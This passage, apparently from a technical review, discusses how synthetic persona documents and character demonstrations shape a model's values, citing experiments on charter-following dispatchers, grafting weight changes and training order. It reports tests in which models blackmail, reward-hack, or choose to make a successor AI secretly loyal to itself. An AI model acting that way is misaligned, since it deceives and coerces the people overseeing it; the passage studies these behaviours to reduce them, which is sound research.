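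The instructions forbid invented facts about the constitution, named experts, dates and links. They also ask for a range of opinions, including some criticism of the constitution, but any behaviour attributed to Claude must be consistent with it. This is a sensible distinction for Petrel's developers to copy, because a sceptical columnist makes the collection more realistic, while a story in which Petrel bluffs would demonstrate the wrong behaviour.

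Rewriting seems to matter more than any other step, at least for demonstrations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite of the advice replies, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. Leaving out the rewrite of the users' questions raised it only to 2%. Google DeepMind reached a similar view from experience and recommends reserving the most capable model for criticism and rewriting if money is short. The rewriting model should be allowed to start from scratch.

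For each demonstration, the DeepMind team had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invent a situation in which one trait would matter and turn it into a user's message. They also generated a reply without mentioning the trait, and if it was full of platitudes, they could revise the message to demand closer attention to the details. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered the message with the trait in its system prompt, and refined the answer in a separate session. The team then removed unrealistic examples and near-duplicates.

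Before drafting documents, the team planned which trait the text would show, what Gemini would do to show it, and how the reader would learn the reason. An observer might infer the reason, or someone might quote Gemini's explanation. The team also found that a bare list of traits led to stories that forced in traits where they didn't belong. Their most successful source document explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them. The team did not test these choices separately, so this is practical advice more than an established result.

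A collection of examples can teach the wrong lesson even if each example is reasonable. The team once wrote demonstrations in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. The trained model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Petrel's developers could make the same mistake by showing only questions that Petrel is unsure about. The documents also repeated a pattern in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that it was right.

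To find such patterns, the team had a language model look through batches of examples for recurring features, merged the features that appeared in more than one batch, and counted each in a larger sample. Two appeared in more than a fifth of the chat data: opening with emotional reassurance and opening with a direct verdict on the user's premise. Removing the examples with reassuring openings reduced such openings in the trained model's replies from 26% to 20%. It did not change how often the model confirmed delusions, so a test score can fail to reveal a habit the model learned from its data.

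### Evidence about the order itself

Most of these experiments show that documents, demonstrations or both are useful. They don't show that documents should come first, because none of them tested the opposite order with the same documents and character demonstrations. Baines and colleagues came close when they compared putting the documents before instruction tuning with putting them after nine-tenths of it, but the dispatcher demonstrations came last in both cases.

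The nearest evidence is about the order of documents and general chat training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, either before or after 200,000 general instruction examples. The control was trained on the instruction examples but no animal welfare documents.

| | Control | Documents first | Documents last |
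|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the trait (out of 100) | 29 | 46 | 66 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 82% | 92% | 3% |

Putting the documents last made the trait stronger but left the model almost unable to solve school mathematics problems. It also made the model much more likely to treat invented people, companies and products as real, even ones that the documents never mentioned. This second effect was slight when the documents came first. A lower learning rate reduced the damage to mathematics but also weakened the trait. Order may not account for all of the differences between the two runs, because the documents-first run mixed in general text and the documents-last run apparently did not.

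Apollo Research, a safety organisation, describes similar damage in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. It trained models on documents after they had finished post-training. Afterwards, gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its replies in gibberish, but Kimi K2.5 almost never did. A later chat stage may repair some of the harm. Khursheed and colleagues also began with a finished chat model. Its scores on science questions and instruction following dropped after document training, but had nearly returned to their original level by the end of the demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

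Later chat training can remove most of the benefit of training on documents. Nutter and colleagues tested a 120-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on constitutional documents. Before chat training, that team had measured a blackmail rate of 0%, compared with 19% for a control model trained on general text. After general chat training, the rate was 31.5% for the model trained on constitutional documents and 37% for the control.

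Nutter and colleagues then took the weight change produced by the documents and added it to the control model after its chat training. The blackmail rate fell to 1.2%. The documents had a much stronger effect when nothing came after them, which is a point against putting them first. This method avoids training a chat model directly on prose, but it made the model's preferences somewhat less consistent. The researchers did not train the combined model further.

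The result conflicts with Anthropic's, where documents still had a large effect after general chat training, possibly because Kutasov and colleagues used only a small amount of chat data. The two projects also differ in their models, documents and chat examples. Neither result shows what happens when the later chat data demonstrates the same character, which could strengthen the documents' effect instead of weakening it.

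For now, the best reason to put documents first is practical, in that the final stage then teaches the model to converse and the developer avoids the damage that raw prose can do to a finished assistant. It is plausible that a model must learn from the documents before it can interpret the demonstrations correctly, but nobody has tested this against the reverse order. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same persona documents, character demonstrations and general chat data, and reverse only the order of the documents and demonstrations in one copy.

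## What the demonstrations must cover and what happens when they conflict with the documents

In the dispatcher experiments, documents could determine which motive a model learned because every demonstration fitted both motives. Real demonstrations are rarely so consistent. Some will contradict the documents by mistake, and some rules in the documents will never appear in a demonstration. Baines and colleagues tested both problems in the same setting.

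### One dispatch decision

The models assign crews to trading runs in an invented world. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill is at least equal to the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with more recorded deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry rank. A crew's price doesn't affect the assignment. A dispatcher who wants profit ignores these rules and picks the cheapest crew, because the payment for the run is fixed.

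In one demonstration, a clerk on the night shift needs a crew for run R328. The run takes three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4, requires experience in tide timing and pays 700 coins. All five crews have that experience, and none has reached the weekly limit.

| Crew | Skill | Fixed fees | Daily rate per sailor | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 105 | 20 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 285 | 15 | 510 |
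| Ilyan | 3 | 345 | 30 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 290 | 35 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 215 | 45 | 890 |

Only Kest is skilled enough, so the charter requires Kest. Kest is also the cheapest, at 105 + (20 × 3 × 5) = 405 coins, which leaves a profit of 295. The assistant replies only "Assignment: R328=Kest", which doesn't show whether it chose Kest to follow the charter or to save money.

If Kest's fixed fees were 465 coins, its total would be 765, one and a half times Uvara's price. That is about the average gap in the tests. The charter would still require Kest, but a dispatcher who wanted profit would choose Uvara. A demonstration of this case would reveal the dispatcher's motive, and the answer "Uvara" would contradict documents about the charter.

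### The effect of 164 conflicting demonstrations

For the main experiment, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents (47.5 million unique tokens, each seen four times). After further training on the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents picked the charter's crew in 90% of the test decisions, and the model trained on profit documents picked the cheapest crew in 92%.

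The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the demonstrations with cases in which the assistant acted on the opposite motive. The charter model picked the charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the profit model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time. They also ran the experiment with 164 demonstrations that clearly favoured the charter. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model picked the charter's crew.

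| Model | Earlier documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | General text | 22 | 8 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65 | 9 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General text | 43 | 10 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75 | 5 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General text | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |

When 2% of the demonstrations favoured profit, the charter documents made almost no difference. Adding more documents didn't help much. After training on a billion tokens of them, GLM-4.5-Air picked the charter's crew only 17% of the time.

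The last column is more encouraging for a developer. On Gemma 3 12B, 164 clear demonstrations without any charter documents worked as well as 50 million tokens of documents followed by ambiguous demonstrations, and writing 164 clear demonstrations costs far less than producing that many documents. Combining the documents with the clear demonstrations worked better than either approach.

After the conflicting examples, the profit model still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's, 46% to 38%, so Baines and colleagues overstate the result when they say the examples reversed the preference in both directions. A model trained only on general text picked the cheapest crew 9% of the time after the same demonstrations, so the profit documents had kept much of their effect. The profit model was the only one that clearly resisted the conflicting examples.

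The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. At 300 to 1,200 tokens each, the 164 demonstrations would total about 49,000 to 197,000 tokens, so the two larger figures are possible and the smallest is slightly too low. The loss is computed only on the assistant's replies, which make up about 2% of each demonstration, so the model learned directly from perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. It is safer to describe the result by the number of demonstrations than by the number of tokens.

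### Why so few examples matter

The 2% of demonstrations that conflict with the charter matter more than their number suggests. The other 98% fit both motives, so every demonstration that could distinguish the motives favoured the wrong one. A dispatcher who followed the charter but made occasional mistakes would not make one in every case where following it was expensive.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the odds after training on the documents are nine to one in favour of the charter, two demonstrations that are each nine times as likely under the profit motive as under the charter change the odds to nine to one in favour of profit.

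In another run, including equal numbers of demonstrations for each motive also removed most of the documents' effect, whichever motive the documents described. In that run, 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. A model that fits such data well will choose each crew about half the time when the motives differ, so the documents can have little influence on its choice.

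The conflicting demonstrations also made the charter model sensitive to price. When 2% of the demonstrations favoured profit, the model followed the charter less often as the extra cost of the charter's crew rose, whereas after ambiguous demonstrations it followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the extra cost. A test in which following the charter costs little extra could therefore miss much of the damage. Asking the model about the charter could miss it too, because the model still recited the charter as well as before.

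When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B models trained on charter documents to follow the charter, without listing its rules, the models did not follow it significantly more often. Only a prompt that listed all the rules helped restore the behaviour.

### Conflicts outside the dispatcher setting

A more typical collection would contain many demonstrations that clearly support the documents and a few that contradict them. Baines and colleagues came closer to this case when they tested the approach in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), whose documents had greatly reduced harmful behaviour in agentic tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write an opposing reply to the question in each of the roughly 10,000 chat demonstrations, then replaced some of the original replies with the opposing ones.

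When 2% of the replies were opposing ones, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% with training on both documents and demonstrations, and from 44% to 65% with training on demonstrations alone. With 20% opposing replies, the model trained on both reached 67%, its rate before either kind of training. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the replies were opposing ones.

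The documents therefore still helped at every level of conflict tested, unlike the charter documents. But the harmful rate rose fivefold even with only one opposing reply for every 49 supporting ones. The opposing replies came from ordinary chat, while the tests involved an assistant working with tools, so a bad example can affect behaviour in very different situations.

Li and colleagues found greater resistance to opposing examples. However, their graph shows a harmful rate of about 50% with no opposing examples, while they report 5% elsewhere for the same training. A model that already misbehaves half the time has less room to get worse, so the graph probably makes the documents look more protective than they are.

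*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that documents failed to contain the effects of later training. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 200 million tokens of documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. They hoped a model with this belief could learn to exploit tests without becoming misaligned more generally, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues had more success with documents that gave meaning to a new token, though only on one of their three model sizes.

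### Rules that no demonstration covers

Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a run. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but wrote demonstrations in which only five affected the answer. The two held-out clauses were the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals. In the R328 demonstration, for example, every crew has one deferral and no more than two runs that week, so a model could ignore both clauses and still answer correctly.

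Every demonstration in this test clearly favoured the charter. Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without charter documents, so the documents added nothing there. On decisions that depended on a held-out rule, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B complied 37% of the time with them and 26% without them.

The researchers call this generalisation weak. That seems a little harsh for GLM-4.5-Air, as the documents closed more than 40% of the gap between its score without them and the near-perfect score on demonstrated rules. But a dispatcher that breaks a known rule in almost half of the relevant cases is unreliable. Gemma's improvement is small enough that it could partly be chance.

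### Worked examples inside the documents

About half of the charter documents include a worked example of a decision. One is a memo about four crews competing for run 882-A. Each has completed 14 runs that year and has waited 18 days since its last one. Pearltide has four deferrals and a registry rank of 104, and Foxstar has two deferrals and a rank of 12. An operator tries to assign Foxstar because of its lower rank, but according to the memo, deferrals take priority over rank, so the run goes to Pearltide. A model that had learned only the demonstrated rules would also choose Foxstar.

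The other half are qualitative. A matching memo explains that clerks must compare deferrals before registry ranks. It briefly mentions a crew with three deferrals and another with one, but doesn't apply the procedure to a full set of crews. The comparison is therefore between complete worked cases and descriptions with short illustrations.

Baines and colleagues replaced the worked documents about the two held-out rules with the same number of tokens of qualitative documents. They report that this reduced the documents' benefit "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma 3 27B, but they don't define the factor. If it is the share of the benefit that remained, GLM's compliance fell from 53% to about 44% and Gemma's from 37% to about 30%. If it is the share lost, GLM's fell to about 28% and Gemma's to about 33%. Worked examples helped both models under either reading, but it's unclear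 which model depended on them more.

In an experiment on Gemma 3 12B, researchers removed the worked examples for every clause from the charter documents, then trained the model on ambiguous demonstrations. The model picked the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked examples and 22% with no charter documents. Removing the examples therefore eliminated about two-thirds of the documents' benefit.

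Removing worked examples from the profit documents made almost no difference. "Choose the lowest total price" is a much simpler rule than the charter, so a description may be enough for a model to apply it. If that is the explanation, developers need worked examples most for rules that involve several steps or exceptions.

This finding weakens one of the main hopes for persona documents, that a description can teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate. It also suggests a partial remedy. Developers who cannot produce a realistic transcript of a rare or dangerous situation can still write an account of one in which the assistant notices the problem, weighs its options and acts.

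### Learning some rules at the expense of others

Baines and colleagues also invented Python 4, a fictional version of the Python programming language, and wrote documents describing its rules. Four of the rules appear in the later demonstrations, including ending every line with two semicolons and counting list positions from 1. Another four do not:

- Boolean operators are in capitals, as in AND.
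- Large whole numbers have underscores between groups of digits, as in 12_000.
- A negative list position removes an item instead of counting from the end.
- The @ sign multiplies nested lists as matrices.

The demonstrations were coding problems with correct Python 4 solutions, mixed with 10% ordinary chat. None of the solutions used the four held-out rules. The researchers then gave the model problems that each called for one rule and measured how often it used that rule. The scores are percentages, averaged over the four rules in each group.

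| Model | Rules | No demonstrations | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Demonstrated | 16 | 81 | 83 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Held out | 48 | 25 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Demonstrated | 39 | 91 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Held out | 60 | 59 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76 | 90 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Held out | 75 | 68 | 50 |

After training on the documents, the models could apply many of the held-out rules, but they used them less as they trained on demonstrations of the other rules. This further training undid much of what they had learned from the documents, even though nothing in the demonstrations contradicted it. They still used the held-out rules more than models trained without the documents, which almost never did.

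Baines and colleagues found this surprising and did not establish the cause. The model may have inferred from the demonstrations that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes. Alternatively, training on a narrow set of solutions may have weakened the model's use of the other rules without any such inference. The decline was uneven. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of capitalised operators fell from 65% to 22%, while digit grouping rose slightly from 57% to 62%.

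Models could stop using the held-out rules without lowering their coding scores. After the demonstrations, they solved more problems, including some whose reference solutions used held-out rules, which they solved with workarounds such as multiplying matrices without the @ sign. A developer who measured only whether the code worked would have concluded that the models were learning the whole language.

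For Petrel, thousands of demonstrations about uncertainty could weaken traits that appear only in the documents, such as correcting a user's mistaken assumption. Each important trait needs some demonstrations, or at least a test before and after the demonstration stage.

### How much weight these experiments can bear

The main effects are large enough to be convincing, but most of the figures come from one training run each. Thousands of test decisions make each figure precise for that model but don't show how much another run would differ. Gemma 3 27B models trained only on general text picked the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time after ambiguous demonstrations, with no consistent trend as the amount of text increased. A difference of 10 or 15 points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but the fall from 90% to 13% is much too large to dismiss.

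The task is also artificial. Its rules are arbitrary and each has a single correct answer, whereas a pretrained model has already learned about traits such as honesty and connected them with many others. Those connections could make such a trait harder to override. On the other hand, no one tried to persuade the dispatcher models to abandon the charter.

The demonstrations were also unusually uninformative, since most replies were one line long and gave no reasons. Adding phrases such as "sign-off complete under the Charter" to the replies had no strong effect on Gemma 3 12B, but these phrases only named a rule without explaining it. Kutasov and colleagues had much better results with replies that discussed the ethical reasons for a decision. Nobody has tested whether such explanations would protect a model against a few conflicting examples.

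The training recipe may matter too. The instruction tuning was short, and the demonstration stage contained only dispatch decisions. Arcadia Impact, which publicly released Gemma 3 12B checkpoints from the project as *scimt dispatch models*, notes that the models lose general ability late in this stage. A broader mixture might weaken the documents' effect less. Replacing the demonstrations with reinforcement learning weakened that effect further. Baines and colleagues built their recipe from public descriptions and expect large AI companies to have better recipes.

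These limits make it unwise to treat 2% as a general threshold. The practical advice depends less on them, since checking demonstrations takes few resources compared with training on hundreds of millions of tokens of documents.

### Auditing the demonstrations

An audit should compare each demonstration with the documents before training. The following procedure is based on these experiments, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

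1. List every rule or trait in the documents, and next to each one write the most plausible competing motive. For Petrel's admissions of uncertainty, that could be avoiding blame.
2. For each demonstration, work out how an assistant with each motive would reply. A script can do this for dispatch decisions. For chat, a language model can answer the user's message once with each motive in its system prompt.
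3. Record whether the actual reply fits both motives, supports the intended one or contradicts it. Note which rules changed the reply, because a rule that is merely mentioned has not been demonstrated.
4. For each rule, count the supporting and contradicting demonstrations, leaving out those that fit both motives.
5. Replace the contradicting replies, and add clear examples for any rule that has few or none. Where a demonstration is impractical, add worked cases to the documents.
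6. Train a trial model and test it on cases where the motives lead to different actions, including some where the right action is costly. Test every rule separately, both before and after the demonstration stage.

For Petrel, step 3 would mark the town hall conversation as uninformative and a plain answer about the Marlow 3's pressure limit as supporting accuracy. If a few demonstrations add needless warnings to facts Petrel knows, and none gives a plain answer, the collection has the same flaw as the collection with 164 conflicting dispatch decisions.

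An automated check of all the demonstrations for contradictions with the documents, followed by a person reading the flagged examples, is more reliable than reading a small sample. If 2% of the demonstrations contradict the documents, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 150, or about 1,500 if the rate is 0.2%.

The rules may also need revision. In an early version of the dispatcher setting, the charter did not settle every case, and the models defaulted to the cheapest of the remaining crews. Baines and colleagues discovered this only when they tested a trained model. They recommend writing simple tests in advance for cases with an obvious answer, and trying a new setting by training an existing chat model on the documents before starting the full run.

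To fill gaps in coverage, developers can generate demonstrations one trait at a time. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) did this for 66 values, including engaging with people without condescension. For each value, a language model listed 100 relevant conversation topics, wrote varied questions on each, and answered them while its system prompt described the value. Filtering for quality and adherence to the description left 5,000 examples per value. Petrel's developers would probably need far fewer per trait, but generating them separately makes it easy to see which traits have none.

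Removing demonstrations of an unwanted trait from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Gemini acquired during supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates. Dropping some small sets of prompts left these traits in place, but keeping the same prompts and having a different model write the replies removed the traits. One possible reason is that many other replies contain forms of the trait too mild for a filter to detect.

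This is why step 5 recommends replacing contradicting replies instead of deleting them, preferably with a model that doesn't have the unwanted trait. For the same reason, a collection can pass every check on individual examples and still teach the wrong behaviour, so the audit needs the trial model in step 6.

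## Choosing the checkpoint and the point in training for the documents

Once the documents and demonstrations agree, Petrel's developers must decide which checkpoint to train on the documents. The four options differ in how much training the developers must repeat whenever the documents change.

| Where the documents go | Model that trains on them | What a revision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | A new model | Repeating everything |
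| Midtraining, or a short stage after it | A base model | Repeating the document stage and all chat training |
| After instruction tuning | A chat model | Repeating the document stage and anything after it |
| Grafting | A base model, whose weight change the developers add to a chat model | Repeating the document stage only |

### Pretraining or midtraining

Tice and colleagues compared early and late insertion in detail. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including nearly all discussion of AI and much harmless text. Others had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. These documents made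 up about 1% of the total.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 questions, which come from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents.

Before any chat training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action in 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced these rates to 31% and 22%, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced them to 9% and 6%. Adding documents worked better than filtering even on questions without matching documents. However, both sets of questions concern similar dangers in the same multiple-choice format. Stories about kind AI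 companions, added during midtraining, were much less effective, so some of the benefit probably came from how closely the documents resembled the test.

The researchers then varied when the models saw the documents. Some models had them throughout pretraining and midtraining (5.5 billion tokens), and some only during midtraining (500 million). Others had the same 500 million tokens in a short final stage, mixed with an equal amount of replay. Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning. The scores are the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions, with a prompt that identifies the model as an AI.

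| Documents added | Timing | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45 | 41 |
| None, AI text filtered out | | 31 | 31 |
| Well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 9 | 12 |
| Well-behaved AIs | Midtraining | 6 | 20 |
| Well-behaved AIs | Final stage | 1 | 14 |
| Badly behaved AIs | Throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Badly behaved AIs | Midtraining | 67 | 47 |
| Badly behaved AIs | Final stage | 74 | 48 |

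Before post-training, documents inserted later had a larger effect, whether they improved or worsened the models' behaviour. After post-training, documents about good behaviour still helped wherever they had been inserted, but less than before. Tice and colleagues attribute the decline to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned misuse by users rather than AIs that deceive people or seek power.

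Inserting the documents throughout training kept a two-point lead over inserting them in the final stage, but the lead vanished when the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant (9.3% against 9.4%). Among models trained on filtered data and tested without a system prompt, final-stage insertion did better, at 12% against 16%. With one training run per condition, the two methods are effectively tied. Late insertion is therefore preferable, because it took less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens and could start from an existing base model. It also scored slightly higher on average across seven ability tests, at 47% against 45%, compared with 49% for the model without added documents. A complete run cost about $35,000 even at this small size.

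Midtraining did worst of the three positions under every system prompt, with or without filtering. It used the same 500 million tokens as the final stage but spread them through a hundred times as much other text. Concentration may therefore matter as much as position, and the experiment didn't separate the two.

The model trained with bad examples throughout ended with a lower misalignment rate (27%) than the model with no added documents (41%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But this model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, when the share of bad examples had not changed, and they have no clear explanation for this. This unexpected drop is a reason not to rely on the smaller differences in the table.

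Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. All the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. The benefit of the documents lasted, but so did the improvements post-training had made in other models, so the test doesn't show that what a model learns in pretraining lasts longer than what it learns later. The test was also fairly gentle, since the models had already practised the multiple-choice questions in chat format.

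*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a stronger case for starting early, arguing that values introduced after pretraining can be a thin layer over tendencies the model already has. The researchers appended first-person moral reflections to 10% of the pretraining documents. The paper reports that adversarial attacks on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with the reflections from the start succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than attacks on a model trained without them. This result may not carry over to persona documents, because they describe an assistant from the outside, while the reflections show one reasoning in its own voice.

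### Training a chat model on the documents

Tice and colleagues never put documents after chat training, but Google DeepMind's team trained on documents starting from a Gemini 3 Flash checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The model lost some abilities as a result, which also made the safety tests hard to interpret, because a model that could no longer call tools could look like one that was refusing to do something harmful.

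The team speculates that moving to a pretrained checkpoint, which had no chat training for the documents to undo, may have eased these losses. It also mixed ordinary chat data with the character demonstrations and changed how it wrote the documents, generally without comprehensive ablations (experiments that remove or change one thing at a time) of the document changes, so how much the new checkpoint contributed is unknown.

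Nutter and colleagues isolated the effect of the checkpoint using the intermediate models of Olmo 3 32B. They trained a LoRA adapter on their animal welfare documents at four points: before chat training, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, and on the final chat model. They then added each adapter to the final model and used two measures to check for damage. The reality gap measures how much more likely the model rates the existence of real people, places and products than that of invented ones. Decisiveness measures how strongly the model prefers one item to another, from 0 for no preference to 100 for complete certainty.

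| Model that trained on the documents | Reality gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 61 |
| Base model | 70 | 63 |
| Any of the three later checkpoints | 42–49 | 32–44 |

The base model is the furthest from the final one, so distance between checkpoints can't explain the damage. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to make a checkpoint a poor starting point for training on documents. However, starting from the base model produced a weaker trait, which scored 42 out of 100, compared with 57 when the final model trained on the documents directly. In the version of Olmo trained for long reasoning, the scores were closer, at 51 and 55.

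Developers who have access only to a chat model can start every document with a marker that is excluded from the loss, so that the model associates the documents with the marker. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced the average probability the model gave to invented things being real from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the trained traits by about 13 points.

Baines and colleagues compared positions more closely in the dispatcher setting. They gave Gemma 3 12B the same documents before 100 million tokens of instruction tuning, after the first 90 million of those tokens, or through a separate weight change added to the instruction-tuned model. They then trained all three versions on the same ambiguous demonstrations. They present the outcome only as a graph and don't say which position did best. A small difference would mean little anyway, because models of this size trained only on general text picked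 the charter's crew anywhere from 18% to 29% of the time.

### Adding the documents' weight change to a chat model

To add a technical manual to a chat model, *DKL* used a method that Nutter and colleagues call grafting. The developer trains the base model on the documents, then adds the resulting weight change, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the chat model's weights.

The calculation applies to each weight separately. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after document training and 0.62 in the chat model. Document training changed it by 0.03, so its grafted value is 0.65 when $\alpha$ is 1. The base and chat models must have the same architecture, and the chat model should descend from the base model.

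Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ be the weights of the two models, and $\Delta_{\text{docs}}$ the change that the documents made to the base model. With $\alpha = 1$, the grafted weights are:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{docs}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The last term is the change that chat training made to a model that had never seen the documents. Chat training done after document training could produce a different change, so a graft leaves out any influence the documents would have had on what the model learned from chat training.

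In some experiments, Nutter and colleagues measured how training on the documents changed the model's weights by comparing the result with a model trained on the same amount of general text, rather than with the base model. This removes the changes that any extra training would have caused.

The grafting tests covered two widely used chat models and four trained traits, including concern for animal welfare and a habit of self-promotion. The table gives averages across the traits.

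| Model | Method | Trait strength | Reality gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No documents | 25 | 87 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chat model trains on documents | 61 | 31 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Graft | 54 | 70 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 27 | 78 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat model trains on documents | 75 | 23 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Graft | 43 | 66 | 73 |

The Qwen chat model trained directly on the documents gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the graft and 1% for the original model. The graft on Llama expressed the traits much more weakly, so part of its advantage might come from having learned less. A separate experiment with false facts on Qwen3-14B makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nutter and colleagues stopped the direct training early, when the chat model's belief in the facts scored about the same as the graft's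 (84 against 82). By then, the chat model's score on a set of general tests had fallen from 79 to 66, while the graft scored 78.

The advantage was smaller on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Grafting avoided 61% of the lost decisiveness there, but only 37% of the damage to the reality gap.

A graft can mislead about how large an effect the documents will have in a full training run. In the comparison of documents before and after instruction data, the graft scored 72 for trait strength and solved 65% of the school mathematics problems, while the run with the documents first scored 46 and solved 92%. The graft on the 120-billion-parameter model also made the constitutional documents look far more effective against blackmail than they were after full chat training. Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting for seeing the direction of the documents' effect, but these results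 suggest it is unreliable for measuring the size.

Demonstrations are harder to graft than documents. Nutter and colleagues also trained models on conversations containing bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Training the chat model directly produced misaligned answers 15% of the time. The graft produced almost no misaligned answers at normal strength and reached 16% only when they tripled $\alpha$. This favors grafting the documents first and then training the combined model on demonstrations.

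Two experiments tried a version of this. On Llama 3.3 70B, later training on chat transcripts reduced the graft's deficit in trait strength from 32 points to 2. Baines and colleagues grafted charter documents onto Gemma 4 26B, then trained the model on the ambiguous dispatcher demonstrations. After the demonstrations, the share of decisions in which it picked the charter's crew rose from 26% to 40%, compared with a rise from 17% to 20% for a graft made from general text. The larger increase with the charter graft suggests that grafted documents can still influence what a model learns from later demonstrations, although each figure comes from one run and the charter graft had trained on nearly four times as many tokens.

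Grafting is most useful to Petrel's developers while the documents are still changing, because they can compare drafts by adding the weight change from training on each one to the current chat model. When they settle on a collection, they should train a late base checkpoint on it, run the full chat training, and measure the character again. If most of the effect has disappeared, a graft followed by training on Petrel's demonstrations is a reasonable alternative.

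### Whether questions should still come first

Pre-instruction-tuning puts questions before the new documents, but this warm-up is very different from full chat training, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the case for a base checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues used roughly 8,500 short question-answer pairs, while the post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiments used millions of conversations that also covered safety, coding, mathematics and tool use.

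The warm-up is meant to help the model recall facts, while starting from the base checkpoint is meant to protect its conversational skills. A brief warm-up creates few conversational skills to lose, and the full chat training still comes afterwards.

A developer could therefore follow both by training the base model first on documents about other invented assistants, mixed with questions about them, then on Petrel's documents, and finally on general chat and Petrel's demonstrations. The questions should ask what an assistant does and why, in varied wording, so that the model doesn't learn one fixed style of reply. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence for persona documents.

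Even if the warm-up worked, it might improve the model's answers about Petrel but not its behaviour, since researchers have tested pre-instruction-tuning almost entirely on recall. A warm-up is also less necessary if the base model has already seen many questions, as Tice and colleagues' models had after midtraining on a billion tokens of multiple-choice material.

Putting demonstrations of the character before the documents would be a more radical change. A limited search found no experiment that compared this order with the usual one using the same material. A model that already behaves like Petrel might learn more from an explanation of its behaviour, or it might lose some of that behaviour while training on the documents.

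## Preventing forgetting between stages with replay

Whichever checkpoint Petrel's developers choose, the model will usually go through at least one more training stage after the documents, and each stage can undo part of what it learned in the one before. Developers usually counter this by replaying earlier data. How well this works depends on what the model would otherwise forget and which data they replay.

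### Four kinds of forgetting

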